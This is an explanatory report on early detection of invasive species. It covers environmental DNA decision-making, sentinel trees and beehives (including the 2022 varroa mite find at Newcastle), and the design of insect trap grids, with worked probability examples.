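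A manager's attitude to risk matters most near the threshold. At *p* = 0.2, doing nothing has a slightly higher average score than inspection (88 against 85.6), but its score could range from 40 to 100, while inspection scores between 76 and 88. A manager who wants to avoid the worst outcome would reasonably choose inspection despite its lower average.

### Jordanelle Reservoir and Sebago Lake

*Using structured decision making to evaluate potential management responses* (Sepulveda, Smith and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Jordanelle Reservoir in Utah. The detections were hypothetical, and nobody had found mussel DNA there. USGS staff predicted the consequences with the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, the state wildlife agency and a regional water district (USGS, *Predicted consequences of detecting dreissenid mussel eDNA in Jordanelle Reservoir Utah, 2021*). The actions ranged from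 doing nothing to intensive and expensive control.

The best action was "delayed containment", in which managers would immediately try to confirm the detection by methods other than DNA, then inspect every departing boat. The sampling increased public support because it showed that managers were checking before they imposed restrictions. The inspections reduced the chance of mussels reaching other waters in the region. Delayed containment had the lowest downside risk and the highest upside gains, so cautious and bold managers would both choose it. The result held when the analysts varied their assumptions.

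In *Are Environmental DNA Methods Ready for Aquatic Invasive Species Management?*, Sepulveda, Nelson and colleagues cite an estimate that established mussels would cost Montana US$234 million a year. Just over half would come from lost tourism and fishing and from boat maintenance, and most of the rest from clogged irrigation systems, power plants and water works. Montana spent US$6.5 million on preventing aquatic invasions in 2018, about 3% of the estimated annual loss. A programme of this size would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the full loss in a single year by three percentage points.

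Removing the mussels is a poor alternative to containing them. Sepulveda, Nelson and colleagues consider removal impossible once adults have established. Firestone (2025), in *Eradication efforts of zebra mussels in Colorado*, counts about 33 control attempts in North America, 14 of them with one copper-based product. That product has worked in laboratories and small field trials but remains largely untested in larger waters.

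Sepulveda, Dumoulin and colleagues (2023), in *When are environmental DNA early detections of invasive species actionable?*, repeated the exercise for Sebago Lake in Maine, with hypothetical detections of an introduced water plant, *Najas minor*. They concluded that a positive would not justify new action, because the plant could invade only limited parts of the lake and the agencies' existing management already reduced the harm to an acceptable level.

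The example above shows how this can happen however reliable the DNA test is. Suppose the invader has little room to grow and existing measures are working, so that doing nothing extra scores 85 on preventing spread even if the invader is present. A new response would raise this score only to 95, at the same cost as the boat inspections. Doing nothing extra then has the higher overall score whether the invader is present (91 to 85) or absent (100 to 88). Even knowing for certain that the plant was there would not change the choice, so DNA sampling to decide whether to respond would waste money.

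The detections in both lakes were hypothetical, and experts estimated the consequences. The studies therefore show which action fits the experts' predictions and the managers' priorities, but they cannot show that boat inspections would stop mussels. A manager who expected inspectors to miss most mussels would have to redo the Utah calculation.

DNA is also useful when different results would lead to different actions. On the Colorado River below Lake Powell, samples can help show whether invasive fish are breeding in the river or coming through the dam. USGS's *Early detection of aquatic threats* explains that managers could change the river's flow or temperature if the fish are breeding there, or block passage through the dam if they are arriving that way.

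### What confirmation adds and what it costs

Managers usually want a physical specimen before they start control measures, because DNA alone does not prove that the organism is there. Sepulveda, Nelson and colleagues observe that failing to find one gives managers a justification for doing nothing. But surveyors usually sample DNA because nets and tows rarely catch scarce animals, so a true positive will often go unconfirmed.

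Suppose officials think a positive DNA result has a 50% chance of meaning that living mussels are present, and then take 20 plankton tows. If each tow has a 2% to 4% chance of detecting rare mussels, 20 tows would find them only 33% to 56% of the time. If all 20 are empty, the officials should lower their estimate from 50% to between 31% and 40%. Depending on the costs, that could still be high enough to justify inspecting boats.

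Confirmation also takes time. Plankton tows work only in the warmer seasons, when mussel larvae are in the water. Sepulveda, Amberg and Hanson (2019), in *Using environmental DNA to extend the window of early detection*, tested whether DNA could help outside those months by sampling a Montana reservoir in June and October 2017, when the water was colder than the mussels prefer. They judged DNA sampling highly sensitive and useful in colder seasons. But officials who get a positive in October may have to wait until the following summer for a tow to confirm it. If departing boats had a 2% chance each month of carrying mussels to a new lake, the chance of spread during an eight-month wait would be about 15%.

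Acting without confirmation can be expensive as well. Biologists found mussel larvae in Montana in 2016, and agencies in the region moved more than US$13 million into prevention and early detection. By 2020, nobody had found another mussel in the state. The mussels may have arrived and then died out, which no test of the original sample could have predicted.

Authorities act on DNA alone in some fields. In England, they can stop a developer from building on a wetland where a test finds DNA of the great crested newt, a protected species. Since 2017, Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, has accepted results only from laboratories that take part in blind tests. Water managers use DNA tests for bacteria when they decide whether to close a lake to the public. A US court accepted carp DNA as evidence in 2010. Sepulveda, Nelson and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable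 enough, and that managers mainly lack a plan for handling the uncertainty.

One proposal is a decision tree that managers and scientists agree on before anyone takes a sample. The tree defines a positive result, lists the possible responses, and records how much loss managers would tolerate at each lake. Managers might act after one or two positives at a lake that supplies irrigation water, but wait for repeated positives at a lake where conditions do not suit the invader. This avoids applying one fixed rule to every lake, but it depends on how well managers estimate the losses that waiting would cause.

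### Automated samplers and field tests

USGS's READI-Net programme aims to make DNA surveys cheaper and more regular by combining robotic samplers, shared laboratory standards and tests for several species. USGS's *READI-Net* describes a portable sampler from Smith-Root that collects up to eight samples, and a larger one, still under development at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, that would collect 144. At one sample a day, the larger machine could run for nearly five months, which would help where currents carry DNA past a site only on some days. USGS expects the programme to lower costs and improve the odds of finding a new arrival, but these are aims, and its description reports no invader that a robot found first.

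Field tests could shorten the wait for results. Ordinary PCR needs a machine that repeatedly heats and cools the sample. *Wanted Dead or Alive* (2026), a review of DNA and RNA methods in biosecurity, describes a test that runs at a constant temperature of about 37°C and needs no expensive laboratory equipment. The test has detected DNA from common carp and medaka, a small Asian fish. Feist and Lance (2021) review tests for mussels, some of which also run at a constant temperature.

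The U.S. Department of Agriculture is developing a rapid DNA test for invasive rats on Pacific islands. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of eDNA Technology for Invasive Species Detection*, a student report for the department, Baumgartner, Eshaghi and colleagues (2025) conclude that the test would save money and time while giving accurate results. The test was still unfinished when they made this forecast.

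In February 2026, researchers in Florida announced a test that uses digital PCR, which counts individual copies of DNA, to look for the Asian swamp eel and the bullseye snakehead in the same water sample. In controlled experiments, it detected snakehead DNA within five minutes of a fish entering the water, according to the University of Florida's *Researchers create DNA detection tool*. It also correctly gave positive results in canals where people had already seen the fish. These trials do not measure how often it would detect the first few fish in a new canal. The researchers plan to set up a sampling network across the Everglades.

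### RNA and longer DNA

Some newer tests look for signs that the DNA is fresh, which could help distinguish DNA shed by living animals from DNA left by the carcasses, bird droppings and fish-market waste that complicated the Chicago results. *RNA*, the working copy cells make of their genes, breaks down faster than DNA. *Wanted Dead or Alive* reports that messenger RNA is detectable for up to 24 hours after an animal's removal and ribosomal RNA for up to three days, while short pieces of DNA can last for weeks.

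That speed also makes RNA easy to miss. In the first trial on a large animal, the grass carp, a general test found only a trace of RNA and a more specific one found none. Ribosomal RNA is more plentiful, but parts of it are so similar across species that many published tests could also match common bacteria. When the review appeared in May 2026, nobody had shown in a real biosecurity survey that a positive RNA test reliably means a living target animal is present.

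Long pieces of DNA are easier to handle than RNA and disappear faster than short ones. In an experiment with bottlenose dolphins, a piece of 2,746 genetic letters fell below the detection limit within three days of the animals' removal, while a piece of 79 letters lasted more than eight days. In another study, a test for a 719-letter piece detected less DNA from carcasses and fish-market wastewater than a test for a 127-letter piece. But detecting long pieces does not rule out dead fish as the source. Researchers using them in an aquarium still detected plenty of DNA from the mackerel that staff fed to the animals.

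### Sequencing many species at once

Metabarcoding can detect species that nobody was looking for, unlike a test for a single species. Pappalardo, Pagenkopp Lohan and colleagues note in *What's in a name?* that it regularly detects introduced species that conventional surveys miss, and in some cases has found them before anyone caught one. It can also misidentify species. In ballast water from 2017, software assigned six sequences to *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human relative that died out about 200,000 years ago. A manual check showed that the DNA almost certainly came from a modern person.

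An error that matched a plausible invader would be much harder to spot. The researchers suggest three checks: how strong the signal is, whether the species could realistically have reached the place and survived there, and how securely the sequence identifies it. The number of sequences alone is a poor guide to strength because it rises with the size of the run. One sequence in a run of 100,000 corresponds to 500 in a run of 50 million. Finding the species again in separate PCRs, and especially in separate water samples, is more convincing. If nobody has sequenced the invader itself, the best match in the reference library may be its closest relative.

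Pappalardo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a confirmed detection. A general biodiversity survey can safely discard the faintest signals, but managers watching for a particularly damaging species may want to follow them up.

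## Sentinel trees and sentinel beehives

Staff who use sentinel trees or beehives check the same place repeatedly for invasive species. Foresters plant a country's own tree species abroad to learn which foreign insects and diseases could attack them if those pests reached the country. They also plant trees near ports at home, which can reveal pests that have recently landed. Australia keeps beehives at its ports for the same reason.

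### European trees in China

Inspectors mostly look for known pests, but some of the worst invaders had done little damage before they arrived. The emerald ash borer, for example, does relatively little harm to ash trees in its native East Asia. Roques, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Planting Sentinel European Trees in Eastern Asia as a Novel Method*, looked for such species by exposing European trees to Asian insects. They shipped 1,100 seedlings, 1 to 1.5 m tall, from French nurseries to two sites in China about 1,200 km apart.

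In May 2007 the team planted 100 seedlings each of cork oak, holm oak, silver fir and cypress in a nursery district outside Beijing. A year later it planted the same four species, plus sessile oak, beech and hornbeam, again 100 of each, on a small farm surrounded by forest near Fuyang in eastern China. From May to October every year until 2011, researchers examined every seedling, monthly at Beijing and fortnightly at Fuyang. They recorded any damage and beat each seedling over a sheet to dislodge insects.

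Roques and colleagues collected 104 insect species, 96 at Fuyang and 8 at Beijing, with none in common. Sessile oak alone had 71. At Fuyang the number of species rose steadily for three years and then levelled off, so watching the same seedlings for longer would probably have added little. Because many of the insects may have fed on the seedlings only briefly, the team concentrated on 38 species seen on more than five seedlings in at least two different years, and considered these capable of switching to European trees. They also reared larvae of six species to adulthood on the seedlings, which is stronger evidence that an insect could live on the tree.

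European border inspections had found almost none of the 104 insects, and few experts would have predicted them from their habits in China. At least 26 of the 38 normally feed on crops or fruit trees or have a very broad diet.

The researchers also considered how each species might travel when judging how dangerous it was. Beetles whose larvae eat roots were among the most frequent visitors, but importers usually buy seedlings without soil, and the adult beetles are large and easy to see. A bagworm moth (*Pteroma*) and a sawfly (*Caliroa*) worried the team more, because both may spend the winter as eggs on twigs, which inspectors could easily overlook. In quarantine tests in France, the bagworm developed well on most of the European broadleaved trees tested and quickly stripped their leaves.

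According to a news article in *Science* (2020), scientists found a beetle destroying American sweetgums planted near Shanghai and reported in 2017 that it could threaten forests in the south-eastern United States. China banned imports of the tree to prevent further damage. One of the scientists, Jiri Hulcr of the University of Florida, then began planting North American trees in several Chinese provinces, and by 2020 his team had found eight insect species of concern.

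### Why the predictions are incomplete

The seedlings in China had trunks only 1 to 1.5 cm thick, and the researchers found no insects boring into their stems or branches. A planting like this would probably have missed the emerald ash borer, the wood-boring beetle that shows why the method is needed. Researchers would have to wait years for the trees to grow large enough to attract such insects.

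By November 2010, only 99 of the 400 seedlings at Beijing and 86 of the 700 at Fuyang were still alive. Insects had damaged the roots of about a third of the dead seedlings at Fuyang, but Roques and colleagues thought that most had died for other reasons, such as lack of water. The Fuyang seedlings had gone unwatered during several weeks in quarantine before planting. Weak trees can attract insects that would leave healthy trees alone, so a list of insects found on them may include some that pose little threat to European forests.

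Identification was slow as well. The team could name only 27 of the 104 species and place another 25 in a genus. Many of the insects were larvae, for which few identification guides exist, and DNA databases covered some groups poorly. This limits how governments can use the results. As Morales-Rodríguez, Anslan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Forewarned is forearmed*, plant health agencies normally assess the risk from a pest only after someone has formally described it. The origin of fungi can also be uncertain. Vettraino, Roques and colleagues (2015), in *Sentinel Trees as a Tool to Forecast Invasions of Alien Plant Pathogens*, studied fungi on the oaks at Fuyang, but nobody had tested the planting stock for fungi before export, so the researchers could not confirm that the fungi were Asian and had not come from France with the seedlings.

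Botanical gardens avoid some of these difficulties because their foreign trees are already mature, although they usually have only a few of each species. Another approach is to plant Asian species in Asia. For *Sentinel nurseries to assess the phytosanitary risks from insect pests* (2018), Kenis, Li and colleagues used two nurseries in China to grow five species that the country exports to Europe, and recorded the insects for two years. Such a nursery shows which insects a shipment might carry, but not how badly they would damage European trees.

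Planting abroad also depends on local consent. A farmer in China saw insect damage in one of Roques's plantings and destroyed the planting, unaware that the researchers wanted the damage. Other possible partners withdrew because they feared that the trees would bring European pests to Asia.

### Trees at the Port of Tacoma

Trees near the point of entry can reveal a pest after it has arrived, and botanical gardens have sometimes served this purpose by accident. The gardens are also a likely route for pests, because they hold many kinds of tree and often receive new plants. *Towards a global sentinel plants research strategy* (Migliorini, Auger-Rozenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists chestnut blight in the United States among the diseases that first entered a country through a botanical garden.

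In 2024, Washington State University scientists and their partners planted sentinel trees at the Port of Tacoma in Washington State. They chose a site beside a busy truck route and close to a cargo terminal. The port calls it the first sentinel planting at an American port. It has a dozen species, including pine, oak, cherry and crabapple, with 18 trees of each spread over three plots, or about 216 in all. The U.S. Forest Service's international office funded the two-year, $200,000 pilot, according to the university's *Sentinel plantings to guard against invasive pests, diseases at Washington ports* (2023).

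The researchers plan to check the trees every month and hope to use them for at least ten years, much longer than the initial grant covers. The university expects staff time and expertise to limit the project more than space, because inspectors must know the diseases already in the area to recognise a new one. The port's account describes a newly planted stand and reports no finds, so there is no published evidence yet of how well the planting works.

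Eighteen trees is a small number if the surrounding area has many others that suit the same pest. Suppose that *n* sentinel trees stand among *N* other suitable trees within an insect's reach, and that each sentinel is *a* times as attractive as an ordinary tree. The chance that an arriving insect settles on a sentinel is then

*an* / (*an* + *N*).

In an invented example, ten beetles arrive at a port with 18 sentinel oaks and 2,000 other oaks. If all the trees are equally attractive, each beetle has a 0.9% chance of choosing a sentinel, and the chance that at least one does is about 9%. If the sentinels are five times as attractive, that chance rises to 36%. With equal attraction but only 100 other oaks, it is 81%. An industrial port with few trees is therefore a better site than the edge of a forest.

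Stress made the results from China harder to interpret, but it could be useful here. If weak trees attract more insects, they are more likely to receive a new arrival, and it does not matter that the insect might have ignored a healthy tree. Baited traps attract insects with a scent instead. Even when a beetle settles on a sentinel tree, someone still has to notice it at a monthly inspection, when the damage may be slight.

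### Varroa mites at the Port of Newcastle

Australia has kept beehives at its ports for much longer, and they have produced a major first detection. The varroa mite (*Varroa destructor*) is a parasite that feeds on honeybees and their young and spreads viruses between them. Untreated colonies usually die within three years. Until 2022 Australia was the only major honey-producing country without the mite. Its National Bee Pest Surveillance Program keeps hives at high-risk ports, and biosecurity officers inspect them every six weeks, according to CSIRO, the national science agency. The officers put a sticky mat in each hive to trap mites that fall off the bees, then send it to a laboratory. Beekeepers and officials elsewhere use the same method with a strip of pesticide that kills mites.

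On 20 June 2022 officers collected mats from the sentinel hives at the Port of Newcastle, in New South Wales. A state laboratory identified varroa mites on 22 June, and further tests confirmed the species the next day. The port had six sentinel hives at three sites, and officers killed the bees in all of them within 24 hours of the first identification. The first reports mentioned mites in two hives, but later examination found one mite in each of two hives and five in a third, according to the *National Varroa Mite (Varroa destructor) Response Plan* (2024).

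From the start of 2022, the national programme paid for sentinel hives at only one port in New South Wales, Port Botany in Sydney. The state's primary industries department kept the hives at Newcastle and Port Kembla going because it considered those ports higher risk. Bourke, Page and colleagues (2024), in *First detection and initial distribution of Varroa destructor in New South Wales*, think that without the Newcastle hives the mite would probably have gone unnoticed for many more months. Beekeepers would meanwhile have taken infested hives to pollinate almonds and blueberries, which together need more than 215,000 hives. The researchers worked for the department that ran the Newcastle hives, but their conclusion is consistent with the mite's biology, since beekeepers may see no obvious signs of mites for 12 to 24 months after an infestation begins.

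New Zealand's experience also suggests that the hives saved time. When beekeeping authorities there first detected varroa in Auckland in April 2000, it had probably been present for three to five years. By July they had concluded that eradication was unlikely to succeed.

Beekeepers had not found the mite in Australia through their own tests. Each year New South Wales asks beekeepers to do a "sugar shake", shaking a sample of bees in powdered sugar to dislodge any mites. In early 2022 they sent in more than 1,000 results, including many negative ones from the coast. The mite may well have been there already. If one apiary in 1,000 had been infested, a random sample of 1,000 apiaries would have missed every infested one about 37% of the time. Even when the sample included an infested apiary, the test could have missed a light infestation.

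### How long the mite had been there

Investigators found more mites in hives next to the sentinels than in the sentinels themselves, so the sentinels' mites probably came from those hives. From the number of mites, they estimated that the first had reached the area no earlier than late February 2022, probably on bees that drifted in from more heavily infested colonies to the north. The sentinels therefore revealed the mite within about four months of its arrival nearby.

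Varroa mite had already been in the country for some time when it was found. Officials knew of nine infested premises by 28 June and 38 by 12 July. The New South Wales Department of Primary Industries put the total at 59 on 1 August (NSW DPI, 2022), and it reached 100 by the end of September. Much of the increase came from tracing hive movements and checking more hives, not from new spread.

In the national investigation, *Investigation into the origins of the Varroa mite incursion in Williamtown area* (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2026), infestation rates around Newcastle suggested that the outbreak began between June 2021 and March 2022, though it may have begun earlier. In mid-2023 officials found the mite around Kempsey, about 230 km north of Newcastle. Viruses in the mites and bees linked the two areas and ruled out separate incursions. State officials and CSIRO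 now think that the mite may have reached Kempsey first, or arrived in both places at about the same time. Some beekeepers may also have been suppressing it with treatments, which would make an old infestation look recent. The mite therefore went undetected for at least about three months and possibly well over a year.

Nobody knows how the mite got in. CSIRO first suggested that an infested swarm might have come off a ship at Newcastle, but state officials came to doubt this after finding heavier infestations some distance from the port. Investigators carried out 19 search warrants and found no direct evidence of illegal imports. Genetic tests initially pointed to North America, most probably Canada, but CSIRO later said it had no confidence in any conclusion about the mite's international origin. AHBIC (2026), the beekeeping industry's national council, complained that beekeepers had waited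 nearly four years without learning how the mite arrived.

### Why Australia gave up eradication

The state planned to kill all honeybees, including wild colonies, within 10 km of each infested site and to monitor hives out to 25 km. It also banned beekeepers statewide from moving hives. Officials had prepared for a detection at a port of entry. In the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's webinar *What can we learn from the response to Varroa destructor in Australia* (2025), Chris Anderson, the state's deputy chief plant protection officer, explained what went wrong.

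The response team did not have enough people to search for mites, destroy hives and poison wild colonies everywhere at once. The number of known infested apiaries rose steeply until August 2022 and then barely changed until about the end of the year. Anderson called this "a bit of an illusion around delimitation", because surveillance had slowed and officials could mistake the lack of new finds for containment. Officials moved the work from an emergency team to a long-term programme, which had less access to extra staff. They improved their search methods from January 2023 and found many more infestations. The area under eradication measures grew from 2% of the state in the early phases to 6% by September.

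Kempsey was outside the original quarantine area, so beekeepers kept moving hives there for at least a year after the Newcastle find. Some beekeepers also failed to do the required tests or report the results, and officials learned of infestations too late to contain them. Support for the programme was falling. In January 2023 its measures directly affected about one in six registered beekeepers in the state, and by September about one in three. Many objected to destroying hives and using pesticides.

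In late August 2023 officials found the mite in the Riverina and Sunraysia, farming regions far from the coast, and on 19 September the national decision-making group agreed that eradication was no longer technically feasible. The attempt had cost A$101 million. By January 2024 the response team had destroyed 47,060 hives. Beekeepers now have to control the mite themselves, which is becoming harder because it is developing resistance to the chemicals they use. In 2026 mites in New South Wales and Queensland showed resistance to pyrethroids and amitraz, the only synthetic miticides registered against the mite in Australia, according to *Beyond chemical miticides*.

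Earlier detection would have left fewer infested apiaries to find, but eradication might still have failed. No country had eradicated varroa before, and the programme also lacked staff, containment and, eventually, the cooperation of beekeepers.

### Inspection intervals, hive numbers and location

Even a perfect inspection can find a mite only on the day someone does it. If inspections are *T* weeks apart and each finds an infestation with probability *p*, the average time between a mite entering the hive and its detection is

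*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2).

The first inspection comes on average *T*/2 weeks after the mite enters, and each failed inspection adds another *T* weeks.

| Chance that one inspection finds the mite | Average delay, inspections every 6 weeks | Average delay, inspections every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 50% | 9 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 20% | 27 weeks | 13.5 weeks |

Halving the interval halves the delay, but raising the sensitivity from 20% to 50% cuts it by two thirds without extra visits. The formula treats *p* as constant, although in practice it rises as mites multiply, so the longest delays in the table are probably overestimates. Spread also accelerates during the delay. If the number of infested apiaries doubles every eight weeks, it grows about 2.2 times in nine weeks and about tenfold in 27. Identifying the find takes additional time, though at Newcastle this was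 only two or three days because laboratory staff knew what to look for.

Season may also affect detection. Mshelbwala, Mulholland and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial and environmental drivers of Varroa destructor detection in New South Wales*, analysed tests at 10,118 apiaries between September 2022 and July 2025, of which 984 were positive. After allowing for differences in location and method, the odds of a positive result were about 14 times higher in summer than in winter. Testing at equal intervals therefore probably gives poorer protection in winter, although the Newcastle mats still revealed the mite in early winter.

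The same data suggest that the choice of test matters. The odds of a positive result were about eight times higher with an alcohol wash, and three times higher with sticky mats, than with a sugar shake. Officials used different tests in different places, so these figures do not measure the tests' sensitivity. The comparison with sugar shakes is especially weak because at most 113 of the apiaries were tested that way.

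More frequent inspections would probably have helped little at Newcastle. The three infested hives had only seven mites in total, which suggests that the mites had entered them recently. Inspections every three weeks might have found the mites a few weeks earlier, but by then the species had perhaps been in Australia for a year or more.

The number of hives mattered more. Three of the six were infested, so if the port had kept only one, chosen at random, it would have had a 50% chance of keeping an infested hive. With two hives the chance of keeping at least one infested hive would have been 80%, and with three 95%. These are also the chances of detection, assuming the mat would reveal even a single mite. Cutting from six hives to one would have saved little money and could easily have delayed the find until the mites spread to the remaining hive.

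The location of the hives probably mattered most. They stood where officials expected a swarm to come ashore, but the mites seem to have reached them from colonies elsewhere in the district. If the infestation started some distance away or at Kempsey, more hives on the dock would not have found it much sooner. A few hives at every port also cannot cover a country with about 672,200 managed hives. The alternative is for beekeepers to test their own. After the Newcastle find, New South Wales required this every 16 weeks and received 17,430 reports covering 261,240 hives. That is far more than any sentinel network could inspect, but the hives are tested less often than sentinel hives, and the scheme fails wherever beekeepers do not comply.

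The Newcastle find shows that sentinel hives can reveal a mite before beekeepers notice it. Hort Innovation, the research body for Australian fruit and vegetable growers, says the find demonstrated that sentinel hives work. Its 2021 to 2025 programme covered 19 ports and collected more than 45,000 surveillance records. In February 2024 a sentinel hive at the Port of Brisbane also yielded a single mite of a related species, *Varroa jacobsoni*, but two successes do not establish how likely the hives are to detect a mite that arrives.

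Neither Anderson's review nor the federal investigation recommended a different inspection interval or number of hives. An earlier committee report from the Parliament of Australia cites a CSIRO review that recommended keeping and improving the sentinel hives, and running studies to measure how efficiently they detect foreign mites.

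## Surveillance around ports: insect traps on land and surveys in harbours

Baited traps are cheap and draw insects from the surrounding area, whereas a sentinel tree or hive detects a pest only if the pest happens to settle on it. Agencies hang the traps around ports, warehouses and other places where imported goods arrive. In harbours, few invaders respond to lures, so agencies hang plates in the water for larvae to settle on, set nets and send down divers.

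### How the chance of capture falls with distance

A lure imitates something an insect seeks, such as food, a host tree or a mate. Trimedlure attracts male Mediterranean fruit flies, and methyl eugenol attracts male oriental fruit flies. Ethanol, which dying trees give off, attracts ambrosia beetles. The insect sticks to a sticky card or drops through a stack of funnels into a collecting cup.

The scent thins as it spreads, so a trap rarely catches distant insects. TrapGrid, a computer model of trapping networks, describes this with the curve

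*P*(*d*) = 1 / cosh(*λd*),

where *P* is the probability that the trap catches an insect *d* metres away in a day, and cosh(*x*) is (e^*x* + e^(−*x*))/2. The quantity 1/*λ*, in metres, measures how attractive the trap is. At that distance the probability is 1/cosh(1), or about 65%. Stutts, Caton and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impacts of trap and lure costs and attractiveness*, used values of 36 m for the oriental fruit fly with methyl eugenol, 10 m for the Mediterranean fruit fly with trimedlure, and only 1.2 m for a weak lure aimed at the tiger longicorn beetle, an Asian pest of mulberry trees.

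For an illustrative trap with 1/*λ* = 20 m, the formula for repeated looks gives the chance of capture over two weeks if the insect stays put:

| Distance from the trap | Chance of capture in a day | Chance over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 65% | over 99% |
| 40 m | 27% | 99% |
| 60 m | 10% | 77% |
| 100 m | 1.3% | 17% |

Beyond about 40 m, a trap's daily chance of catching an insect falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each further 20 m. Leaving the trap out for longer partly compensates for distance, but there is almost no chance of catching an insect 200 m away.

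Insects can move towards a trap or away from it. TrapGrid models this movement with a diffusion coefficient, the area an insect explores in a day. Stutts and colleagues used 110 square metres for the melon fly and 60,000 for the oriental fruit fly, so a sparse network suits the oriental fruit fly much better. Field releases can check the shape of the curve relating catch to distance. *Bounds on Absolute Gypsy Moth (Lymantria dispar dispar) (Lepidoptera: Erebidae) Population Density* reports a simple mathematical relationship between the two, found by releasing male moths at set distances from a trap baited with female scent.

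### From one trap to a grid

An insect inside a grid escapes only if every trap misses it. If the traps work independently, the probability of capture in a day is

1 − (1 − *P*(*d*₁)) × (1 − *P*(*d*₂)) × …,

with one term for each trap.

Suppose traps with 1/*λ* = 20 m stand 200 m apart in a square grid, which takes 25 traps per square kilometre. The worst place for detection is the centre of a square, 141 m from the four nearest traps. An insect there has a 0.7% chance of being caught in a day and a 9% chance in two weeks. Halving the spacing to 100 m takes four times as many traps, but the worst-placed insect is then 71 m from the four nearest traps, and its chance of being caught rises to 22% in a day and 97% in two weeks.

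The curve depends only on the ratio of distance to 1/*λ*, so doubling the lure's attractiveness has the same effect as halving the distance between traps. A lure that works from twice as far therefore needs only a quarter as many traps.

An agency also needs to catch only one insect to detect a population. If 20 insects sit at the worst point of the 200 m grid, each with a 9% chance of capture in two weeks, the chance that the traps catch at least one is about 85%. The traps are much less likely to catch any of the first few arrivals, so a sparse grid usually detects a population only after it has bred.

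The formula overstates the benefit of placing traps close together, because neighbouring traps compete for the same insects when their areas of attraction overlap. According to *Mass Trapping Drosophila suzukii, What Would It Take?*, this competition disappears once the traps are at least twice the radius of attraction apart.

The layout of traps matters less than their density. Berec, Kean and colleagues (2015), in *Designing efficient surveys*, compared random and regular arrangements and found that moving traps around makes detection more efficient when traps are sparse relative to the size of the population. They also concluded that staff can put individual traps in the most likely local spots, such as beside a suitable tree, with little risk of lowering the chance of detection across the wider area.

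### What fruit fly grids achieve and cost

Standard trap grids can miss most of the insects present. For the Mexican fruit fly, a pest of citrus, the U.S. Department of Agriculture's quarantine design uses 760 traps over about 210 square kilometres, with 31 per square kilometre in the centre and two per square kilometre at the edge. Stutts and colleagues simulated a 30-day survey and found an average capture probability of 0.23. A grid for several fruit flies at standard densities gave 0.19 for the Mediterranean fruit fly, 0.30 for the oriental fruit fly and 0.51 for the melon fly. These probabilities are for an average insect, so the chance of catching at least one member of a larger population would be higher. Stutts and colleagues think most managers would aim for a capture probability of about 0.5.

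Most of the money goes on visiting traps. In a baseline survey of 448 traps over 60 days, the traps and lures cost $5,376 and the servicing $12,711. Trap density and survey area had the greatest effect on the total, and the price of a trap had very little. A more attractive lure can therefore save money even if it costs much more. When the researchers doubled both the attractiveness and the price of the Mexican fruit fly lure, 297 traps did slightly better than the original 760, and the cost of the survey fell from $18,548 to $9,214. The number of traps fell by less than the three quarters expected in theory, partly because the researchers kept a minimum density in the outer bands. The trap and lure together could have cost almost $50 instead of $10 before the saving disappeared.

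Combining lures for several species in one trap could also reduce the number of visits, but lures can interfere with one another. *Effect of Lure Combination on Fruit Fly Surveillance Sensitivity* reports field trials in Western Australia in which the average catch of Mediterranean fruit flies fell from 27.9 to 6.8 when the trap held three lures instead of one. The trial team proposed compensating with about three times as many traps. Stutts and colleagues calculated that this would raise the cost from $85,998 to $170,003 and still lower the probability of capturing that fly from 0.19 to 0.04. In Hawaii, where the lures interfered less, combining all three reduced the cost by 19%.

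A single fly in a routine trap may have arrived alone or be one of hundreds, so agencies respond with a denser *delimitation* grid to find out how far the population extends. *Simulation-based evaluation of two insect trapping grids for delimitation surveys* describes the American grid for the Mediterranean fruit fly, which has 1,700 traps, with about 39 per square kilometre at the centre and 3.5 in the outermost band. An agency could not afford to maintain that density across a whole country every season, so the routine network has to be sparser.

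### Beetle traps in the United States

Bark and ambrosia beetles travel in the crates, pallets and loose timber that protect heavy cargo. They breed under bark or inside wood, where inspectors can seldom see them. According to Lower Hudson PRISM, an invasive species partnership in New York State, more than 60 non-native species of these beetles have become established in the United States. Most do little harm to forests, but some have had serious effects.

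In 2001 the U.S. Forest Service began a pilot trapping project with ten target species. Staff chose them by how often border inspectors had intercepted each one, whether it could establish in North America and how much damage it could do. *Identification of Non-Native Bark and Ambrosia Beetles*, by Bauman, Klepzig and Rabaglia, describes funnel traps with different baits, including ethanol for ambrosia beetles and Ipslure for bark beetles.

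The Forest Service also traps insects away from ports, because a crate may leave the port within hours and stay shut until it reaches a warehouse hundreds of kilometres inland. Crews put traps in city parks, arboretums, and woods near the places where packing timber ends up, including landfills, wood recyclers, distribution centres and factories. The CAPS programme looks for about 50 wood-boring species with traps and visual inspections at ports and warehouses.

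*Invasive Forest Pests*, an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, led the department to extend the pilot. In October 2006 the department told the auditors that it had monitored about 80 locations and would make the programme national, which it did in 2007. The pilot involved small sums. Massachusetts, for example, received a $15,000 federal grant to try the system in 2005. A New Zealand study later estimated that each trap costs $328 to $633 a year, including servicing and identification. At that rate, the grant would pay for roughly 25 to 45 traps for a year.

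Much of the work is identification. A general lure such as ethanol also catches native beetles, and specialists must sort through them to find one unfamiliar species. Bauman and colleagues processed thousands of samples. A beetle in an unsorted sample is still undetected, so a backlog delays detection just as a longer interval between trap visits does.

General lures have an advantage because nobody can predict which species will arrive. In *Optimal allocation of resources among general and species-specific tools* (2024), Nguyen, Chu and colleagues note that EU countries mainly use traps for particular species, since EU rules require them to survey for regulated pests, while the United States, New Zealand and Italy rely more on general traps. In their model of four New Zealand port regions, general traps alone reduced the total cost of invasions and surveillance to 11–26% of the cost of doing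 nothing. Traps for particular species reduced it only to 63–68%. The model assumed that these traps detected their targets over five times as well as general traps did, but the targets were only 5% of the species that might arrive.

### Choosing the number of traps

More traps find pests earlier, but at some point another trap costs more than the damage it prevents. In *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species*, Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2013) calculated that point for wood-boring and bark beetles in New Zealand. At the time, the country had no trapping programme for these insects and relied on people inspecting trees and high-risk sites (Resources, *Designing Cost-Efficient Surveillance to Control Invasive Species*).

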